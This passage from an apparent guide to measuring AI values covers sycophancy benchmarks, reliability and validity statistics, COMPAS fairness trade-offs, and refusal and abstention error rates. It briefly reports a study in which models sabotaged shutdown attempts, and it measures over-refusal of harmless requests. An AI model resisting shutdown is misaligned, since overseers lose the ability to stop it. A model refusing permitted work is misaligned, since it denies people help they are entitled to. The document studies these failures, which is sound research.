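They consider criticism the safest use of the method. Using the method to persuade fails when readers dispute what belongs in the analysis. For example, one team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that the link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being was small. Another team disagreed with some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative link between social media and well-being among girls.

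A multiverse analysis fails to answer a research question when its specifications do not all estimate the same quantity, because the variation in the results mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one large multiverse in which most of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once the analyst had settled on a single question.

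Rival definitions seem especially vulnerable to this objection, since the evaluator deliberately uses them to ask different questions. "How honest is this model?" then has no single answer for the grid to estimate. The evaluator can avoid the problem by stating that the purpose is only to describe how a model's score depends on the definition and the instrument. Differences between definitions are then part of the answer, and only variation within a definition counts as measurement error. Rohrer and colleagues similarly accept that an analysis can include different questions when its aim is to document how much researchers' choices vary.

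That purpose rules out some common uses of the results, such as treating the share of specifications that favour a model as the probability that it is better, or using one p-value for all the definitions together. Hullman's blog post about the same paper, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, distinguishes between using a multiverse to acknowledge uncertainty and using it to avoid a difficult theoretical decision. Someone choosing a model for a hospital still has to decide which kind of honesty its patients need, however many specifications they run.

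Other parts of the criticism still apply. Two evaluators may build different grids for the same value, and registering a grid in advance does not make others agree with it. Hundreds of results are also hard to read, and their number can make an evaluation look more complete than it is. Keeping the definitions on a separate axis helps with disputes about what to include, because a reader who rejects the ignorance definition can ignore its results and use the rest. That would be impossible if the evaluator had published only an average.

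## Finding out why the measures disagree

Two measures of one value can disagree because their scores are noisy, because each partly measures its own format, or because they measure different behaviours. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be more test questions, a new prompt template, or reporting the scores under separate names. Sycophancy is a good test case because several of its benchmarks conflict.

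### Checking that the models are the same

Ye and colleagues use the opposite rankings of Gemini in SycEval and ELEPHANT as an example of benchmarks that measure different behaviours. They describe the rankings as covering the same models, but Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in SycEval, while Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in *ELEPHANT*, the published version of their study.

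| | SycEval | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|
| Google model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Comparison models | ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seven open-weight models |
| What counts | Changing an answer to match the user's objection | Validating users, avoiding direct advice, accepting their framing, or siding with whichever party is asking |
| Gemini's result | 62.47%, the highest of three | Closest to zero, or tied for it, on 7 of 11 scores |

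How Gemini compares with other models in ELEPHANT depends on the type of question. When Reddit users had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, Gemini validated the poster about as often as human commenters did, while GPT-4o did so 76 percentage points more often than the commenters. On ordinary requests for advice, Gemini validated users 52 points more often than humans did, slightly above the 50-point average across all models.

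GPT-4o, the closest match between the models in the two studies, also changed rank. It had the lowest sycophancy rate in SycEval, at 56.71%, but scored higher than both Gemini and Claude on all 11 ELEPHANT measures. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks because only three developers' models appear in both studies, and two unrelated rankings of three models would be exact opposites one time in six.

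SycEval's total also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which many people would not call sycophantic. These made up about three-quarters of the changes it counted. A model that starts with more wrong answers has more opportunities to make such changes, so the total may partly reflect accuracy. Yang and colleagues avoid this by counting only changes from right to wrong.

The results of a developer's older models are a poor guide to its later ones. The older Gemini did well on ELEPHANT, which includes personal conflicts. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic of ten newer models when responding to personal and workplace conflicts.

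An evaluator could settle much of this by running both benchmarks on both versions of Gemini 1.5 and on GPT-4o. If Pro scored well above Flash on both benchmarks, the difference between versions would explain at least part of the conflict. If both versions scored above GPT-4o on SycEval and below it on ELEPHANT, the conflict would come from the difference between the benchmarks.

### Noise and small samples of models

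Suppose two sycophancy tests have a correlation, *r*, of 0.30 across a group of models, where 1 would mean that their scores rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Noise in either test lowers this figure. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r* ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

A test's reliability is the correlation we would expect between its scores and those from a repeat of the test. If two tests have an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.30 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55. Noise would explain part of the disagreement, but even perfectly reliable versions of these tests would agree only moderately.

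To estimate reliability, the evaluator can split a test's questions into two random halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the evaluator converts the correlation, *h*, to 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*). If the halves correlate at 0.33, the reliability of the full test is about 0.50.

Any bias from a judge or template that both halves share will raise the reliability estimate. The correction removes only noise that differs between the halves. It can also produce a value above 1, usually because the evaluator has underestimated a reliability or tested few models.

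Having too few models is often a bigger problem than having too few questions. The usual 95% interval for a correlation comes from converting *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), adding and subtracting 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3) for *n* models, and converting back. For *r* = 0.30 across 12 models, the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.75, so the tests could be measuring nearly the same thing or be negatively correlated. At the same *r*, it would take 44 models for the interval to exclude zero. The correction for unreliability doesn't help, because it widens the interval as it increases the estimate.

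The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one family share much of their training. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models from 31 families and resampled whole families to calculate their intervals. A correlation of 0.30 would have an interval of 0.03 to 0.53 if the 53 models were independent. If they were only as informative as 31 independent models, the interval would widen to −0.06 to 0.59.

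Correlations can also be low because the models barely differ. Desai and colleagues left out four benchmarks on which the best model scored little better than the median one. They left out four more whose rankings agreed poorly with published results for the same benchmarks, apparently because of how the models formatted their answers. The average correlation with the published rankings was 0.25 for those four and 0.74 for ten others. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so this was a rough check.

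The sycophancy benchmark Syco-bench shows why evaluators should check for noise first. Its four tests measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusional statements. The tests are generally only weakly related. According to the benchmark's website, each test may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or some may fit the concept poorly. A third possibility is that some of the scores are unreliable, which the evaluator can check by splitting each test in half and comparing the halves.

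### Separating the behaviour from the method

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method, or disagree because they use different ones. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to check for this. The evaluator measures at least two properties by at least two methods and correlates every pair of results.

Here is an invented matrix for 60 models. "Caving" means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and "praise" means praising poor work. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chooses a reply from a list. In the open-ended tests, it writes its own reply, which a judge labels. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

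| | Caving, multiple choice | Praise, multiple choice | Caving, open-ended | Praise, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Praise, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Caving, open-ended | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Praise, open-ended | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.75) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which deals with ergonomic assessments, gives Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. Applied to this example, they work as follows:

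1. Look at the reliabilities. They should be the highest figures in the matrix, and they are.
2. Compare each behaviour with itself across methods. The figures are 0.45 for caving and 0.40 for praise. Both are clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity.
3. Compare those figures with the ones for different behaviours measured by different methods, 0.15 and 0.10. The same behaviour should correlate more strongly, and it does.
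4. Compare them with the figures for different behaviours measured by the same method, 0.60 and 0.55. The same behaviour should again correlate more strongly, but here it does not.

The matrix fails at the last step because caving and praise seem closely related when the evaluator measures both in the same way, but almost unrelated when the methods differ. If one tendency produced both behaviours, they would also correlate across methods. More likely, some models do well or badly at multiple choice in general, and the judge favours some models' writing. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended tests would have seen the 0.55 correlation and might have concluded that caving and praise were one behaviour.

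The matrix works only if the two methods are truly different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated 25 models' answers on a new personality questionnaire with their answers on an established one. Both methods ask a model to describe itself, so agreement between them could come from a shared style of answering. The study therefore also compared the new questionnaire's scores with people's ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts, and found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

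Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 existing benchmarks. These benchmarks were not designed to cover every combination of property and method, so the researchers grouped them by what they were meant to measure and compared their rankings of the models. Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not, and some pairs labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero.

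The researchers then took benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tried to predict how strongly each pair would correlate. Sharing a scoring format was a stronger predictor of high correlation (a coefficient of 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When they classified formats only by whether they used a language-model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations. Two of the three groups measure capabilities, so the relative importance of format and concept could be different for honesty or sycophancy.

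The bias benchmarks gave a similar result. Model rankings on one benchmark's gender questions were closer to the rankings on its race questions than to those on another benchmark's gender questions. These results give developers little reason to expect that a model with a good "gender bias" score on one benchmark will do well on other gender tests.

### A flaw in SycEval's template

A matrix can detect a method effect, but finding its source usually means reading the prompts. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this for SycEval. SycEval reports more sycophancy when the user objects before the model has answered (61.75%) than afterwards (56.52%), and attributes the difference to timing.

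The prompts can also differ in whether they name an answer. An objection made before the model answers has to name the answer the user prefers, but one made afterwards can simply question the model's answer. The two weakest of SycEval's four levels of objection do only that, so at those levels the prompts differ in both timing and content.

The researchers added the missing condition, an objection that comes after the model's answer and names an alternative. They could then vary whether the objection named an alternative without changing when it came, and vice versa. The table shows how each change affected the share of final answers that matched the user's, in percentage points.

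| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before the model answers, with naming fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Every model followed the user more when the prompt named an answer. When both prompts named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of the five cases, whereas SycEval found the opposite. In the open-ended Llama test, naming an answer had a large effect at the two weakest levels of objection and almost none at the two strongest, where SycEval's prompts already named one. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than whether the prompt named an answer.

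Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction that tells the model how to format its answer. Putting it in the original question instead of the objection raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so the move may not explain the whole effect. A template that affects models in opposite directions can change their ranking, so it is a more serious problem than one that raises every score.

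These figures come from three small open models, whereas SycEval tested large commercial ones, so they cannot be used to correct SycEval's published rates. But Gemini's rate in SycEval was only 5.8 points higher than ChatGPT's, and effects much smaller than these could produce a gap that large.

### Mapping the different behaviours

If two measures are reliable, use several methods and still disagree, they probably measure different things. The first step is to compare their definitions. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours they describe by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. The table shows how many papers cover each type. A paper can cover more than one.

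| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | The user's traits | The user's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Subtle | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

SycEval tests open agreement with factual claims. ELEPHANT mostly tests how a model handles users' opinions and emotions, including subtle behaviours such as accepting their framing. Training a model to defend correct answers could improve its SycEval score without changing its ELEPHANT score, so the two benchmarks could disagree even with perfect data.

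A classification based on definitions cannot show which behaviours go together in practice. For that, researchers often use factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many measures. With one factor, the model is

score on a test = loading × factor + error,

where the loading is how strongly the test reflects the factor. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlations should be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. If the first two tests actually correlate at 0.10, then a single factor with these loadings cannot explain the results, and the analyst tries different loadings or more factors.

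Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, used factor analysis to study how people perceive sycophancy. In three studies with 877 participants in total, people read conversations with chatbots and rated how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and ended with eight, which formed three factors:

- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions.
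- Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

The three factors correlated with one another at 0.27 to 0.62 in the second study and 0.44 to 0.58 in the third. A model with one factor fit much worse than a model with three, but the researchers also found evidence of a general sycophancy factor behind all three. The results support both a total score and a separate score for each factor.

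The total score can hide important differences, though. People trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the last two studies) and more when they seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). These opposing correlations largely cancelled out in the total score, which correlated with trust at only −0.08 and −0.11.

The general factor may partly result from the study design. In the second and third studies, the researchers instructed half of the chatbots to be highly sycophantic and half to challenge the user. Instructions that change several behaviours at once will make those behaviours correlate. The instructions had by far the largest effects on agreement and obsequiousness, which were also the two most closely related factors. Chatbots without such instructions might show weaker correlations.

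These factors also describe differences that people perceive between conversations, so they do not show that models high in obsequiousness are also high in uncritical agreement. To show that, an evaluator would need to factor-analyse scores across many models, which is much harder.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to do this for capabilities. One study used 29 models and found three factors, but the fit was poor (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum). The factor labelled "comprehension" had a 0.70 correlation with the logarithm of model size, so it may have partly measured size. Another study used 591 models and could not separate the abilities its authors expected. It found one general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation.

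Kearns also questions whether there is a stable population of models to generalize to. Companies tend to release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the models change quickly. A factor found in sycophancy scores could just separate one developer's models from another's. An evaluator with a dozen models should report the correlations with their intervals rather than run a factor analysis.

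### Testing for separate mechanisms

Changing one behaviour and checking whether others change too gives stronger evidence that they are connected than showing that they occur together. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) did this inside several open models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They studied sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim even though the model can give the right answer), genuine agreement with a true claim, and praise of the user.

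They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processed responses with and without each behaviour. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for that behaviour:

direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activity should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer.

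In the early layers of one model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The similarity between the direction for praise and each of the other two stayed below 0.2. Pushing the model along one direction strongly changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two. The same pattern appeared in two other models.

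This is good evidence that agreement and praise are separate, at least in simple cases. The main experiments used arithmetic problems and basic facts, although the researchers also report the separation in harder, multi-turn conversations. They made the praise examples by adding flattering remarks to responses, without distinguishing deserved from undeserved praise. A model could have a direction for complimentary language that is unrelated to winning the user's approval.

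Separate mechanisms can also share a cause in training. Cheng and colleagues examined the datasets developers use to teach models which of two responses people prefer. Among responses to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred ones answered indirectly, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. Training on such data could encourage several sycophantic behaviours at once, even if the model later produces them through different mechanisms.

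Attempts to reduce sycophancy by training suggest that some behaviours are linked. Llama-3-8B scored 0.59 for validation on the full set of advice questions. After training only against indirectness, it scored 0.06 on questions held back from training. Its score for accepting the user's framing fell much less, from 0.30 to 0.18. The link could come from the training examples, since the more direct responses may also have been less validating.

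*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) holds that praise and social sycophancy measure one tendency to flatter and affirm users, and that praise is the more explicit form. This is compatible with the steering results, which separate praise from agreement but do not test whether it is also separate from validation or framing. An evaluator could test the claim by measuring praise and validation across many models, with at least two methods for each.

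### Ruling out capability and other simpler explanations

A safety test may also disagree with other safety tests because it measures something other than safety. According to Desai and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. Presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety is called "safetywashing."

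The newer study found the same problem in several areas. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

To check individual benchmarks, the researchers calculated

average correlation with the suspected concept − average correlation with the claimed concept,

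ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. A result above zero suggests that the benchmark has the wrong label. For accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, they compared reasoning with bias and got 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

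By contrast, OR-Bench, which measures refusals of harmless requests, fitted its own group much better than any capability group, with results between −0.62 and −0.52. It targets a specific failure that existing refusal tests could not detect. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on these harmless ones, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

Shared dependence on capability can also make two tests look as if they agree about a value. An evaluator can remove it with a partial correlation. If two tests correlate at *r*, and each correlates with capability at *c*, the partial correlation is

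(*r* − *c*²) ÷ (1 − *c*²).

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.60 and each correlates with capability at 0.75. Controlling for capability, their partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.5625) ÷ (1 − 0.5625), or about 0.09, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement. Kearns proposes a more elaborate statistical model, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It fitted a large set of capability results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and it removed the dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. Applying it to alignment scores would be an extension of that work.

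A test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. More capable models may be more honest by some definitions, since they know more and make fewer false statements. The correlation is a problem mainly when someone uses the score to claim progress beyond what better capabilities would produce.

Evaluators also need to control for other simple explanations. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that asking "Are you sure?" does not distinguish sycophancy from ordinary instability, because a model may change its answer whenever it is asked again. An evaluator can add a condition that repeats the question without expressing doubt. If the model abandons 20% of its correct answers after an objection and 12% after a neutral repeat, the objection accounts for only 8 of those 20 percentage points. Tests that describe the user as,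 say, a conservative or a scientist are similarly ambiguous, because adapting to the user may be legitimate personalization.

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve sycophancy. One study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The measure may have been consistent, but it did not distinguish between two explanations with very different implications for safety.

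### Two views of what validity requires

These checks assume we know what counts as success, and researchers disagree about that. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. A network for sycophancy might predict that caving increases as a user becomes more insistent and after training that rewards approval, and that it correlates only weakly with arithmetic skill. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these predictions.

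The other main view, associated with the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use. The same sycophancy score could support a decision about a mathematics tutor but not about a counselling service. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this view to machine learning in four steps, which would work like this for a hospital choosing a model:

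1. State the inference. The model with the lower caving score will agree less often with patients' mistaken beliefs about their medicines.
2. List what has to be true. The test questions resemble patients' questions, the objections resemble what patients say, and the judge can recognize a medical error.
3. Look for evidence for and against each condition, such as a comparison of the test with real conversations.
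4. Narrow the inference to fit. If all the test conversations were short, the hospital should not assume that the result holds for long ones.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this approach gives too little help with complex properties, because it focuses on how a score is used and leaves open what the score measures. With a network, researchers must specify the property before they build a test. The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that networks rarely pick out a single property, and holds that a valid test requires a real property that causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that we do not know what it would mean for a language model to have a property such as reasoning in that sense. Giving hundreds of tests to one model is also much easier than giving them to one person, so networks for models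 could become much richer.

The two approaches can work together, and rival definitions give a reason to use both. People who define sycophancy as abandoning the truth will expect it to be related to accuracy, but people who define it as excessive flattery may not, so the two groups will draw different networks. Researchers can use a network to check whether an instrument fits one definition, but not to choose between definitions. An argument about use can at least show which definition matters for a particular decision.

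### When measures do not need to agree

Low correlation between measures is a defect only if they should all respond to the same cause. A fever raises the reading on every working thermometer, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty. Many psychological tests rely on the same reasoning. The answer to each question is a symptom of an underlying trait, so dropping one question makes the test less precise without changing what it measures.

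Other measures combine separate parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These ratings do not have to correlate, because each records something that matters on its own. Dropping breathing would change what the score means, even if breathing correlated only weakly with the other ratings.

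Many rival definitions cover different parts of one value, much as the parts of an Apgar score cover different aspects of a newborn's health. A model can mislead a user with a false statement, a misleading omission or too much confidence, and a model that avoids one of these may still do the others. If scores under these definitions correlate weakly, a buyer learns that one score cannot replace the rest. The four tests in Syco-bench may also measure different parts of sycophancy, provided each test is reliable.

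Convergent validity still matters, but the evaluator should look for it within each definition. Two instruments that measure misleading omissions should agree with each other, even if neither agrees with a test for false statements. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the definitions take the place of the traits.

Three results would suggest that the definitions are symptoms of one cause: an improvement in the value would be expected to improve every score, dropping one definition would not change what people understand by the total, and training a model to do better under one definition also improves it under the others, when the training examples differ only in that respect. The opposite results would suggest that the definitions are parts.

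An evaluator who asks these questions only after seeing a low correlation can excuse almost any bad test by saying it measures a separate part of the value. Before testing starts, the evaluator should therefore record in the register which definitions should produce scores that rise and fall together, and how strong a correlation would count as agreement.

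## When the definitions cannot all be satisfied at once

Two definitions of a value can conflict even when the tests for both are reliable. A better model would sometimes satisfy both definitions, but in other cases no model could. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for fairness, largely because of a dispute over software that American courts use to assess defendants.

### The COMPAS dispute

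COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It treated any score above 4 as a higher-risk rating. These figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

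| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

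ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because, among people with a higher-risk rating, about the same share of black and white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the tool from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, who need to know how far they can trust a rating. A defendant whom the tool has wrongly classed as a future criminal sees it very differently.

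*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the unequal error rates follow from a difference in base rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data, it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

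We can derive the connection by counting. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people:

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them.
2. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly.
3. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by this total gives the false positive rate:

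FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that two groups both have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2. If half of one group reoffends, its false positive rate (FPR) is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If a fifth of the other group reoffends, its FPR is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. When base rates differ, a tool that correctly flags anyone can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

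The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap Northpointe could have avoided. With the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, COMPAS would have had an FPR of 27.5% for white defendants, and the gap between the groups would have been 17 points instead of 21.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

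- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

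*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of *p*. Both sides are straight lines in *p*, and two lines that meet at two points are the same line, so *x* must be 1 and *y* must be 0. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair. Each criterion in their proof compares an average between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some average not on the list will differ. For instance, two groups of loan applicants can have the same average income while one has far more very poor applicants.

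This theorem applies even when base rates are equal, but its definition of a violation includes every difference between groups, even those nobody would call unfair. It therefore proves that a checklist cannot rule out every difference, but not that a checklist cannot establish fairness. The proof also does not cover honesty, since most definitions of honesty do not compare groups. By analogy, though, a model that passes five definitions of honesty may still fail a sixth.

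### Refusing requests about two topics

Chouldechova's formula applies to any yes-or-no classification, including a model's decision to refuse a request. A refusal acts as a prediction that the request is harmful, and the three measures become:

- Precision (PPV): the share of refused requests that were harmful.
- Missed harm (FNR): the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.
- Wrongful refusal (FPR): the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

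Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests about computer security, half of them harmful, and 1,000 about medicines, a fifth of them harmful. It refuses 80% of the harmful requests on each topic, and 80% of its refusals on each topic are correct. For computer security, it refuses 400 harmful requests and 100 of the 500 harmless ones. For medicines, it refuses 160 harmful requests and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. A person with a harmless question is therefore four times as likely to be refused when asking about security as when asking about medicines.

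The model can make any two of the measures equal across topics, but the third will then differ. Each cell gives the figure for security, then the figure for medicines.

| Equal measures | Precision | Missed harm | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and missed harm | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| Missed harm and wrongful refusal | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Precision and wrongful refusal | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |

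A safety team reviewing refusals might prefer equal precision, for much the same reason as a judge. A network administrator who keeps meeting refusals would care about equal rates of wrongful refusal. But the model could equalize those rates by refusing another 120 harmless questions about medicines, which would help nobody. Evaluators should therefore report the rates as well as the gaps between them.

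The conflict is only between different kinds of equality, not between withholding dangerous help and answering harmless questions. A model that recognizes harmful requests more accurately can reduce both missed harm and wrongful refusal on every topic.

An evaluator can also hide the conflict by accident. Suppose half the test requests on each topic are harmful, and on both topics the model misses 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 20% of the harmless ones. Its precision is then 80% on both topics, so all three measures are equal across them. In actual use, where only a fifth of requests about medicines are harmful, its precision on that topic would fall to 50%.

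Something similar has happened in research on hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling the data to equalize base rates seemed to achieve parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. An evaluator calculating precision should therefore weight the test results by the mix of requests that users send.

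That mix depends on the definition of harm. If an evaluator counts questions about recreational drug doses as harmful, the share of harmful requests about medicines rises, and the precision changes even if the model's replies stay the same. The calculation also requires sorting every reply into "refused" or "answered". A reply that answers only the safe part of a question fits neither category well, so the definition's entry should include a rule for counting such replies.

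### False answers and withheld answers

Definitions of honesty can conflict in a looser way. Some people will mainly want a model to avoid false answers, while others will also object if it says "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly. A model that can't reliably tell which questions it can answer has to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. If it had to answer all of them, it would get 60 right, but its confidence is only a rough guide to which 60:

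| Confidence | Questions | Would get right | Would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The model can answer when its confidence is at least medium or only when it is high. The table compares these thresholds with perfect self-knowledge.

| When the model answers | Correct answers | False answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
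| Medium or high confidence | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| High confidence only | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Exactly when it would be right | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold prevents ten false answers but also withholds ten more correct ones. If the model could perfectly distinguish its correct answers from its false ones, preventing false answers would no longer conflict with giving correct ones, even if the model could answer no more questions correctly than before.

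Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measured both errors in *Alignment for Honesty*. Their prudence score is the share of questions a model declines among those it cannot answer correctly. Their over-conservativeness score is the share it declines among those it answered correctly before any honesty training or prompting. In the invented example, the lower threshold gives a prudence score of 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5% and an over-conservativeness score of 5 ÷ 60 = 8.3%. The higher threshold raises these to 87.5% and 25%.

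They tested several ways of making Llama 2, then a leading open model, admit ignorance. These are the results for its 13-billion-parameter version on a set of trivia questions:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% |
| A prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% |
| Training to decline questions it got wrong in all ten attempts | 47.7% | 9.9% |
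| The same training, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| The same training, with confidence stated as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% |
| Training on all ten attempts, with "I don't know" in place of each wrong answer | 67.7% | 15.9% |

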